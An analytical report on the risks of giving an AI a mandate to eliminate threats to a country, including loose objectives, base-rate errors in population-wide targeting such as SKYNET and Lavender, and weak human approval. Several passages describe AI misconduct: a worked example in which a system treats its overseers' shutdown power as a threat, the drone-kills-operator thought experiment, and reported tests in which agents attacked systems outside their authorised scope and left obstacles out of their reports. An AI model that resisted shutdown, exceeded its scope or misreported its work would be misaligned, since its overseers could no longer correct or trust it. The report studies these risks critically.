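# The risks of putting AI in charge of a country's defence

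## What it means to put an AI in charge of national defence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images, sort intelligence, draft plans and steer weapons. Putting an AI in charge of national defence would go further, because a government would tell it to protect the country by eliminating threats and leave it to work out what those threats are and deal with them. A threat is a person, group or thing that someone judges likely to cause harm, so calling something a threat is a prediction, even when the evidence is good. Eliminating it may mean killing or capturing people, disrupting a network or disabling a machine. The central worry is that a mandate written with foreign enemies in mind would come to cover the country's own people.

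*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the entity that sets the goals from the system the entity uses to achieve them. The system works in a loop, sensing its surroundings, deciding what to do next and intervening. On this account, a government that orders an AI to eliminate threats sets the goal and puts the AI in charge of the loop.

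The goal is too vague to act on, so somebody has to translate it into lower-level goals, such as watching a stretch of border or disabling a particular launcher. If the AI does the translating, the government controls the wording of the mandate and perhaps not much else. Chin and colleagues add that an entity can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A good deal therefore depends on which decisions the government hands over, and how completely.

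### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision, or a step of one, from a person to an AI system. It can go a short way or a long way:

1. The AI informs. Maven, a project that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) started in 2017, detects and labels objects in imagery and video. Analysts look at what it has flagged and take it from there.
2. The AI recommends. ATWOOD, a system that the US Space Force considered for funding in October 2026, would use simulations to judge whether a mission is feasible and would suggest which weapon to use on which target, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Weighs 8 AI Projects for Fight Tonight Funding*.
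3. The AI acts after approval. The American Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer tracks and ranks incoming aircraft and missiles but an operator must authorise each launch.
4. The AI acts unless vetoed. In its automatic mode, the same Patriot battery fires at whatever its software has classified as hostile, unless the operator stops it.
5. The AI acts alone. The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead inside it, circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives into a radar that it detects. Nobody confirms the target.

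Patriot and Harpy both predate modern machine learning. They follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, so they count as AI only on a broad definition. Even the highest degree of delegation is decades old, and those who tolerate it have done so because its scope (the people, places, data and actions that a mandate covers) is narrow. Harpy acts alone, but only against radars and only where someone has sent it. An AI with a mandate to eliminate threats would be as free to act as Harpy, but nobody would have written down its scope.

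The second degree also covers more than the word "recommends" might suggest. In experiments in 2025, the US Air Force asked software from private firms to solve battlefield problems. Two of the systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. A commander can't read 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so a person or a program has to shorten the list first, and whichever does so makes part of the decision.

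### From detecting a target to striking it

US forces divide the work of hitting a target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something that might be a target, such as a vehicle under trees. Staff fix it by establishing what it is and exactly where, then track it as it moves. Most of the judgment comes in the "target" step, when staff choose a weapon, check the law and the rules of engagement, and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander decides whether to strike. A unit then engages the target by firing at it, and somebody assesses the damage and decides whether to strike again.

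Much of the military AI on public record finds targets, pinpoints their location and tracks them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined ten Pentagon AI projects. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes several of them. The Army plans to fit its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that search for enemy drones and follow them in real time. The Navy is adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed vessels. The Space Force wants software that can tell a disguised weapon in orbit from ordinary debris.

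Having machines do the looking and people do the deciding is less reassuring than it may seem, because the commander relies on information from the earlier steps. If software has labelled a van as a missile carrier, the commander will decide whether to strike it on the assumption that it is one.

Three kinds of software do this work. One is the decision-support system, which sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for a person who formally decides. US Space Command tried out such systems in November 2025 at a meeting of more than 70 of its leaders, where four teams used three AI tools to help prepare the command's campaign order for 2026. Staff checked the output, an approach one organiser described as "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*).

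An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The Pentagon's directive includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode as well as Harpy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what the term means. This disagreement matters when a government promises to limit such weapons.

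An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as software, networks or other machines. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system with agents for operations in computer networks, and the Marine Corps is testing a network of agents that helps battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters. Agents matter most here because one built on a language model would accept the instruction "eliminate threats to the country" and start acting on it, well or badly, while Harpy has no way to process such an instruction.

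### How far delegation has gone

As of December 2026, no publicly known AI system runs a country's whole defence. Each one covers some of the steps, usually for one kind of target or task, and officers remain answerable for its use. A US Senate bill on GovInfo would define that officer, the "designated commander", as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Secret programmes could be different.

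Maven probably comes closest to joining the steps. It began as algorithms for picking out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, puts these detections on a shared map with other intelligence. Staff can use it to turn a detection into a proposed target and pass that target to a unit that can strike. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that US forces had used Maven's algorithms to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. People still made the decision to strike, though how much judgment goes into such an approval is a separate question.

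Beyond Maven, the Air Force intends to buy more than 150 combat-capable "collaborative combat aircraft" by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov. These autonomous aircraft fly alongside crewed fighters, and their software lets one pilot manage several of them. Special Operations Command is working on CHAOS, a system that would let air and sea drones from different makers operate together autonomously.

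The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the best available survey of the Pentagon's use of AI on 14 October 2026. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February, and they told GAO that the true number was probably higher (Mercer, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). The count is a poor measure of how much the department delegates to AI, because a use can be anything from reading satellite pictures to recognising targets.

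GAO sent a questionnaire to the Pentagon office responsible for each of the ten projects it examined more closely. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Four said none of the project's requirements matched the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets, six principles from 2021 that cover areas such as oversight and testing. However, nine offices had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

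Mercer also repeated GAO's warning that ten cases cannot show how common any of this is across the department. The answers may not reflect current practice either, because GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy pushed for speed by calling for an "AI-first" force and setting new timelines for development.

The tenets are also weaker than they sound. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The division that promotes them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for implementing the tenets remained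 unfinished in April, and that the council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

The Pentagon is also planning a much larger organisation for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memorandum creating Project Agincourt to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The command would be a combatant command, one of the top-level commands that run US military operations, and each armed service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

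For now the command is only a concept, according to the National Law Review. The president can create it himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line. A small Pentagon office already coordinates spending on autonomy and is drawing up the plan for the command. Meanwhile, Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, autonomous "fires" (artillery and missiles) and systems that find targets by fiscal year 2028.

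Despite what its name might suggest, an Autonomous Warfare Command would put human officers in charge of a great many machines. Putting an AI in charge of a country's defence, the subject of this report, would go considerably further than anything the Pentagon has announced.

### The argument in six premises

The military-industrial complex is part of the usual explanation for why a country might go as far as putting an AI in charge of its defence. President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, made the phrase famous in his farewell address of 17 January 1961. He used it to describe the combination of "an immense military establishment and a large arms industry", which he thought was new in American life. He thought the country needed both, but warned that together they could gain influence over government, "whether sought or unsought", even if nobody plotted to gain it. Later writers usually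 add the politicians who fund the military, and the term here means all three groups, seen as having a shared interest in military spending.

The argument against putting an AI in charge of defence starts from that interest and runs as follows:

1. Pressure to delegate is strong. Contractors have systems to sell, and governments fear that a rival will move faster. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", alignment being the fit between what an AI does and what people want from it (KJZZ quotes the speech).
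2. "Threat" has no fixed border. An enemy soldier is a threat, and so perhaps is the person who shelters him, or the one who might do so next year.
3. Machines misidentify threats in large populations. When very few people in a population are dangerous, a search of everyone will flag many who are not.
4. Powers that a state builds against foreigners get used at home.
5. Human approval is a weak check. A person may sign off on what the system proposes without really judging it.
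6. Machines do not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do.

A government that gives an AI the job of eliminating threats runs a serious risk of turning a weapon on its own people, including people who have done nothing wrong. This conclusion is not certain, because each premise can hold to a greater or lesser extent. An AI that does exactly what its mandate says would be enough to cause this harm if the mandate is loose and nobody stops it. The AI would not need to rebel or even be very clever. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through AI far below the level of superintelligence.

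Each premise also supports a different part of the argument. If the law clearly defined "threat" and the system could not change that definition, the mandate would be much harder to extend from foreign enemies to citizens, whatever contractors wanted. If human approval worked well, people could catch both that extension and the mistakes before anyone was harmed. But human approval would not stop a government from using the system against its own people if the government also chose the approvers, so the argument also needs the premise about refusing orders.

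## Why an instruction to eliminate threats has no natural stopping point

An army ordered to take a hill is finished once it holds the hill. An AI ordered to eliminate threats has no such end point, because calling someone a threat is a prediction that they may do harm, and the AI could always make that prediction about someone else.

### The order as a formula

Suppose the system keeps a list of everyone who might attack the country, including states, armed groups and individuals. For each of them it estimates the probability *p* of an attack over the next year and the harm *h* that the attack would do. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm from that attacker, and adding up the whole list gives the total risk:

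R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

"Eliminate threats" then means "make R as small as possible". Risk analysts use similar calculations. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) break down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate × success rate × severity, where the two rates together correspond to *p*. They use the breakdown to identify which factors matter most, and warn that their models are not precise estimates. An AI in charge of defence would put the same arithmetic to a much more demanding use, deciding whom to act against.

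The formula has no term for residence, citizenship or what the law allows, so a foreign general and a citizen with the same *p* and *h* count equally. It also omits the harm that the defence itself does. If the system locks up a man who had one chance in a thousand of attacking, R falls slightly, and his loss of liberty is not counted. Most officers would take it for granted that these things matter, but a system that minimises R would choose its actions without regard to them.

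R never reaches zero, either. If each person in a country of 50 million had a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody in a given year, the expected toll would be 50 deaths, although no individual would look dangerous. A system that minimises R can therefore always reduce it a little further, but it has to look at more and more people to do so.

A government could set a threshold and tell the system to stop once R fell below it. This would help, and safety regulators do something similar when they decide how much risk to tolerate from a dam or a drug. But the system itself would estimate R, and every newly discovered group would push the total back above the threshold. Most ministers would also be reluctant to set a threshold, because they would have to say how many deaths from enemy attack the country was prepared to accept.

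### How success abroad turns attention inward

Suppose a country faces 100 units of risk, 90 from abroad and 10 from people at home. A system that divides its effort in proportion to risk will mostly look outward. If it cuts the foreign risk from 90 to 5, the total falls to 15, and two thirds of what remains is domestic. The system will then direct most of its effort at people at home, even though they are no more dangerous than before and its mandate has not changed.

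A system that minimises R would choose where to work by how much risk the next week of work removes, not by these shares, but the result is often the same. Suppose a week's work at first removes 5 units of risk abroad and 1 unit at home. By the time only 5 units remain abroad, the remaining attackers are probably the best hidden and best protected, and a week's work there might remove only half a unit. A week's work at home would then remove twice as much risk as a week's work abroad, even though work at home has not become any easier.

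The shift isn't inevitable. A foreign rival can rebuild, which would push the 5 units back towards 90, and some military equipment, such as submarines, can't be used for domestic tasks like searching flats. A country with a powerful and hostile neighbour might never reach the point at which domestic risk dominates. But if it did, nothing in the objective would limit the system to foreign threats.

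### Winning on points

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) worried about a learning machine that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Engineers couldn't train it on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to learn from. They would have to use war games, which need rules for who wins. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, Wiener thought, the machine could well achieve "a nominal victory on points" at the expense of everything else, including the country's survival. He concluded that people who use such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they "really desire".

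The threat formula allows victories of this kind. One way to reduce R is to reduce *h*, the harm an attack would do, and an attack does little harm to a country that has nothing left to destroy. Another is to surrender to the most dangerous enemy immediately. A third is to confine the whole population to their homes, where they would find it very hard to organise an attack.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of outcome "perverse instantiation", in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way that violates what its makers intended. In one of his examples, people tell an AI to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Bostrom argues that an AI clever enough to do this might also understand that nobody wanted it, and do it anyway, because its goal would still be the one its makers wrote down. Their intentions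 would affect its actions only if they had made those intentions part of the goal.

Wiener also worried that when a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not learn that they should switch it off until it is too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machinery at any time, but he did not know that he needed to. Because an instruction to eliminate threats has no stopping point, people would have to decide when to stop the system, and they would be relying on information that reached them late and perhaps only through the system itself.

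Wiener returned to the subject in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he says that fighting evil is relatively easy when the two sides are clearly divided, but much harder when one must ask every time "where is the friend and where is the enemy?" He was uneasy about leaving that question to a machine. Wiener's easy case is fairly close to a war against a uniformed army and nothing like a search for future attackers among one's own citizens.

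### Adding the law to the formula

The obvious fix is to include the law in the objective, as either a penalty or a prohibition. A penalty adds points each time the system breaks the law, which makes its score worse because lower scores are better. A prohibition removes every unlawful plan before the system compares scores.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. There are 5 units of risk left abroad and 10 at home, and the system is comparing two domestic plans that take equal effort. Prosecuting suspects in court would remove 2 units. Detaining several thousand people without trial would remove 8, but it is illegal and carries a 7-point penalty. The table gives each plan's score, which is the remaining risk plus any penalty. The system picks the plan with the lower score.

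| Rule | Prosecution | Detention without trial | Plan the system picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of law | 13 | 7 | Detention |
| Penalty of 7 | 13 | 14 | Prosecution |
| Penalty of 7, domestic risk estimate doubles | 21 | 16 | Detention |
| Prohibition | 13 | Excluded | Prosecution |
| Prohibition, domestic risk estimate doubles | 21 | Excluded | Prosecution |

With a penalty, the system breaks the law whenever the extra risk it expects to remove exceeds the penalty. At first, detention removes 6 more units of risk than prosecution, so a penalty of 7 is just enough to prevent it. Then the system's estimate of the domestic risk rises to 20 units, and each plan removes twice as much as before. The difference is now 12, so a penalty of 7 is too small. A penalty that restrains the system in quiet times therefore fails when the system detects an emergency, even if there isn't one, and the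 system will make mistakes about who is a threat. A heavier penalty only raises the estimate of risk at which the system breaks the law.

A prohibition holds in both cases, but after the estimate doubles, the lawful plan leaves 21 units of risk where detention would have left 9. If the estimate is right, people will die whom detention would have saved. Anyone who prefers a penalty can cite these deaths, and many constitutions do let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. But constitutions normally specify who may declare the emergency, whereas under a penalty the system in effect declares it by raising an estimate.

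Prohibitions are also harder to write than they look. "Never target a citizen" is no use unless the system can tell who is a citizen. If it has to be certain, it can hardly act against anyone. If it only has to be 95% sure that someone is not a citizen, and its confidence is accurate, about 50 of every 1,000 people it targets at that level will be citizens. A ban also covers only the acts its drafters thought of. A system forbidden to detain people might still pass their names to an agency that is allowed to. A ban on "unlawful" action is only as strict as the law, which the government can change.

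Even so, a prohibition is better than a penalty for anyone who fears that the system will be misused at home. To get around a prohibition, the government has to change a rule, which people can at least notice and contest, whereas a penalty can be outweighed without anyone deciding that it should be.

### When overseers become obstacles

By the same arithmetic, the system's overseers can count as a threat. Suppose that foreign enemies would recover completely if someone switched the system off, raising total risk from 15 units back to 100. If the system estimates a 10% chance of this happening within the year, the overseers' power to switch it off adds 8.5 units to the expected total (10% of 85). All the remaining foreign attackers together account for 5, so removing the overseers' power would reduce expected risk more than defeating every one of those attackers, even though the overseers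 have threatened no one.

Chin and colleagues call the parts of a system's surroundings that get in the way of its goals "disturbances". They say that to stay in control, an entity needs a system with enough capacity to deal with disturbances. An enemy who jams a drone's radio is a disturbance, and so is a judge who orders the drone to land, because the order also gets in the way of the system's goals. But Chin and colleagues also hold that an entity in control must be able to re-set its goals. If the system dealt with the judge's order as it deals with jamming, the government would have lost that ability, even if the system was defending the country well.

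In a democracy, the people who could stop such a system include ministers, judges, legislators and voters, and nearly all of them live in the country. The incentive to remove obstacles therefore gives the system another reason, besides the one in the 90/10 example, to act against people inside the country.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference a now well-known story about an AI turning on its overseer. The simulation he described never took place. In his story, a simulated drone earned points by destroying surface-to-air missiles. Its operator sometimes told it not to fire, which lost it points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn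 from the saga* (2023) quotes his account.

The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a correction on 2 June, reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. In the correction, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

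Two people who had worked on AI at the Pentagon were less sure that the scenario was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, who had helped to develop the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, said that learning systems do surprise people, but rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on their controller. More often they take directions literally or find a flaw in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

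The Hamilton story is a fair illustration of how a penalty can fail, though it is not evidence of what drones do. The penalty covers only killing the operator and leaves in place the reason for doing so, which is that the drone scores more points when nobody can call it off.

D. F. Jones had used the same idea in his novel *Colossus* (1966). The American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that no one can tamper with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it, and the computers end up ruling humanity. The novel isn't evidence about how real machines would behave, but it gives a believable military reason why their builders might deliberately give up the off switch, which is that an enemy could use it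 too.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that continued operation or greater freedom of action could become useful to a system as a means to some other goal, even if the system is not hostile. They write that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily resist intervention. In the worked example, the 8.5 units appear only because the objective includes attacks that would happen after a shutdown. An objective that left them out would give the system no such reason to resist.

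### "Nobody would write so crude an order"

Real military orders come with rules of engagement, lists of forbidden targets and legal review, and the automated weapons now in service have narrow tasks. The objection that no defence ministry would issue a one-line order to minimise risk is therefore a good one for a weapon such as Harpy.

A more detailed order is a weaker answer when an AI is in charge of a whole country's defence. Such a system is attractive because the government doesn't have to think of everything in advance. The more the order spells out, the less the government has delegated, and the less it gains over ordinary software. The system can also end up with the crude objective of eliminating threats without anyone writing it as an order. If officials judge the system by how many threats it has removed, or engineers train it in exercises that award points for removing them,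 it will have a scoring rule much like the formula, whatever its official mandate. Wiener made this point about war games.

Even instructions carefully drafted by specialists can leave gaps. In a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the instructions named the networks that the AI agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the test, and AISI thinks the missing explanation may have contributed. The test used a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks), whereas instructions for defending a country would have to cover a far more complex setting, with citizens in it.

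### "Language models do not maximise a formula"

A more technical objection is that the argument assumes a machine that minimises a formula, whereas the AI agents that armed forces are now testing rely on language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of human text and then from further training on tasks, and they can infer fairly well what people usually mean by an instruction. An agent ordered to "eliminate threats" might well ask which threats, or refuse.

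This objection seriously weakens the argument. The move from 90/10 to two thirds is a deduction about a system that minimises R, not a forecast of what a language-model agent would do. The formula still matters, though, because a ministry could build such a system around a language model. If one program scores people by estimated risk and another assigns surveillance or drones to the highest scores, the combination will follow the formula even if the language model between them has no goals.

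Agents that aren't given a formula can still exceed their authorised scope. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI had spelled out the limits (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

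Persistence seems to be part of the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles and still keep it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A military customer would presumably want this persistence, since an enemy will put many obstacles in the agent's way.

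OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. On that evidence, the newer model isn't obviously safer in this respect.

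These results undermine the assumption that an agent which understands an instruction will also follow it, but they don't show how often a military system would exceed its mandate. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and it said the main limitation was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The tasks involved software, not weapons, and AISI was not testing whether an agent would turn on the people it was supposed to protect. A targeting system with one narrow job might stay within its limits far more reliably than a general-purpose agent.

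The problem also occurs outside simulations. AISI has disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Even a clean test record would provide only limited reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". For an AI in charge of national defence, the most important setting is a major war, which its designers could rehearse only as a game, a difficulty Wiener described in 1960.

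## Why machines misidentify threats in large populations

The worked examples so far assumed the system could estimate *p*, the probability that a particular person will attack. In practice it would have to infer this from indirect evidence such as phone records. Almost nobody in a peaceful country is planning an attack, so even a very accurate system that searches the whole population will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

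### How software scores people

Engineers usually start with examples of people the authorities already consider threats. They collect data on these people and turn it into features, such as whom someone phones, how often they change address and where they spend the night. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that are common among the examples and rare among everyone else, then scores everyone in the population on how closely they fit the pattern. Finally, somebody chooses a threshold, and the software flags everyone who scores above it.

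The authorities seldom have a list of people who are definitely harmless, so engineers can use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains an algorithm on some known threats and a much larger group of unclassified people. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded from an Israeli officer's presentation that military intelligence had used this method to search for militants in Gaza. The organisation argues that the method relies heavily on guesswork in a large population because so much of the data is unconfirmed.

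A score of 80 out of 100 may mean only that someone resembles the known cases more than most people do, not that they have an 80% chance of being a threat. The data also can't determine how high a score should be before someone is treated as a threat. Lowering that threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people, so whoever sets it decides how many innocent people may suffer for each attacker caught. An officer can make that choice for a decision-support system, but an AI with a general mandate to eliminate threats would probably make it itself.

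### One detector, two populations

Imagine a detector that flags 99% of real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. How far an officer can trust its flags depends on the base rate, the share of the population that really has the trait he is looking for. If *b* is the base rate, Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the chance that a flagged person is a real threat:

P(threat | flag) = 0.99b / (0.99b + 0.001(1 − b))

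The top line counts the threats the detector flags, and the bottom line counts everyone it flags. The table applies the rule to a war zone where 1 person in 20 is a combatant, and to a country with 260 million adults, of whom 2,600 are plotting an attack.

| | War zone | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 100,000 | 260 million |
| Real threats | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| Real threats flagged | 4,950 | 2,574 |
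| Other people flagged | 95 | About 260,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 1% |

In the war zone, about 98% of the people on the list are combatants, but in the country as a whole the list has roughly 100 innocent people for each plotter.

The same result is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by 990 (the 99% detection rate divided by the 0.1% false-alarm rate), wherever the detector is used. In the war zone, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to about 52 to 1. In the country as a whole, they start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise only to about 1 to 101.

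An army could therefore test this detector carefully abroad and find that 98 in 100 of its flags are right. If the army then used the same software at home, only 1 in 100 would be right. To make even half of them right, engineers would have to cut the rate of false alarms a hundredfold, to about one person in 100,000.

This is an argument against searching everyone, and a weaker argument against any domestic use of such software. If detectives already had a group in which 1 person in 20 was a plotter, the detector would work as well on that group as it did in the war zone. But they would first need ordinary evidence to find the group.

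The example also overstates the detector's likely accuracy, because it assumes that error rates stay the same when the population changes. An algorithm trained on data about fighters in one country would probably do worse on citizens of another, whose ordinary habits are different.

### SKYNET in Pakistan

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a programme called SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The slides describe a search of about 55 million phone identifiers in a country of some 182 million people. Clues included overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls.

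The NSA had seven known courier phones with which to train its software. Its analysts left out each one in turn, trained the software on the other six and on a sample of ordinary phones, and checked whether it could find the missing one. They also ran it on 100,000 random phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. At a threshold where it missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. Analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

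In a population of 55 million, the 0.18% error rate would wrongly flag 99,000 people, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out, and the 0.008% rate would still wrongly flag 4,400. Nobody has published the true number of couriers. If there were 1,000, which is probably generous, the software would have found 500 of them. About 0.5% of the people it flagged would have been couriers at the higher error rate, and about 10% at the lower one.

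The test was too small to measure these rates precisely. With seven courier phones, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The lower false-alarm rate corresponds to only eight of the 100,000 random phones, and if a couple of those eight belonged to couriers, the true rate was even lower.

The figure of 99,000 also assumes that the NSA treated everyone above the threshold as a suspect, but the slides focus more on the 500 highest scorers. The NSA already had 21 of these people under surveillance, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that their method was working. The evidence is weak, because it shows only that SKYNET tended to pick people the NSA already suspected. It doesn't show whether those suspicions were correct or whether the other 479 people were threats.

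Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the top score among people who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and also noted his employer. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, "absolutely" denied being a member, according to The Intercept (2015), and the NSA declined to answer questions about him. He already had a watch-list number, so the suspicion did not start with the software. But the software had learned to pick out people who travel and phone as couriers do, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel and phone in much the same way. Even when the error rate is 0.1%, the errors fall mostly on people whose work or family brings them close to the enemy.

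Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* sets out a separate dispute over whether SKYNET led to anyone's death. The data scientist Patrick Ball attacked the NSA's method of classifying people as terrorists. Martin Robbins of the Guardian replied that it was unclear whether, or how, anyone had used the results to choose targets. Just Security thought it more likely that such analysis was one source among several. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but this doesn't show that SKYNET supplied the names. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* added that the NSA might since have refined the programme or abandoned it. The slides are therefore poor evidence of what the United States did with SKYNET, though they are good evidence of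 how such a search performs.

### Lavender in Gaza

The claims about Lavender, an Israeli system, are more serious because they concern a list that officers allegedly used for air strikes. They come mainly from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. *‘Lavender’* is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The officers said that the system rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

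About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed wide use of the list. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

That 10% is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas SKYNET's 0.18% was the share of ordinary phones it flagged. If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of roughly 2.3 million residents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16%, almost the same as SKYNET's before the extra training data. Lavender's flags could still be right nine times in ten because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. In the imaginary country of 260 million adults, a rate of 0.16% would put more than 400,000 innocent people on a list with at most 2,600 plotters. The 0.16% is a rough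 estimate, since only the army knows how many residents Lavender scored, but no plausible correction would make Lavender useful for searching a peaceful country.

The 90% figure would also have applied only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said the threshold changed with the demand for targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors kept pressing for more targets.

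Suppose a sample suggests that a list of 20,000 suspected militants is 90% correct, so 2,000 people are on it by mistake. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 names, but only 60% of these people are militants because they fit the pattern less well. The list has grown by half, but the number of mistakes has tripled to 6,000. The list is now only 80% correct, but the estimate from the earlier sample would still be 90%.

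B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. This kind of error is harder to catch than a badly placed threshold, because if the army classes civil defence workers as operatives, a check that uses the army's own definition will count them as correct identifications.

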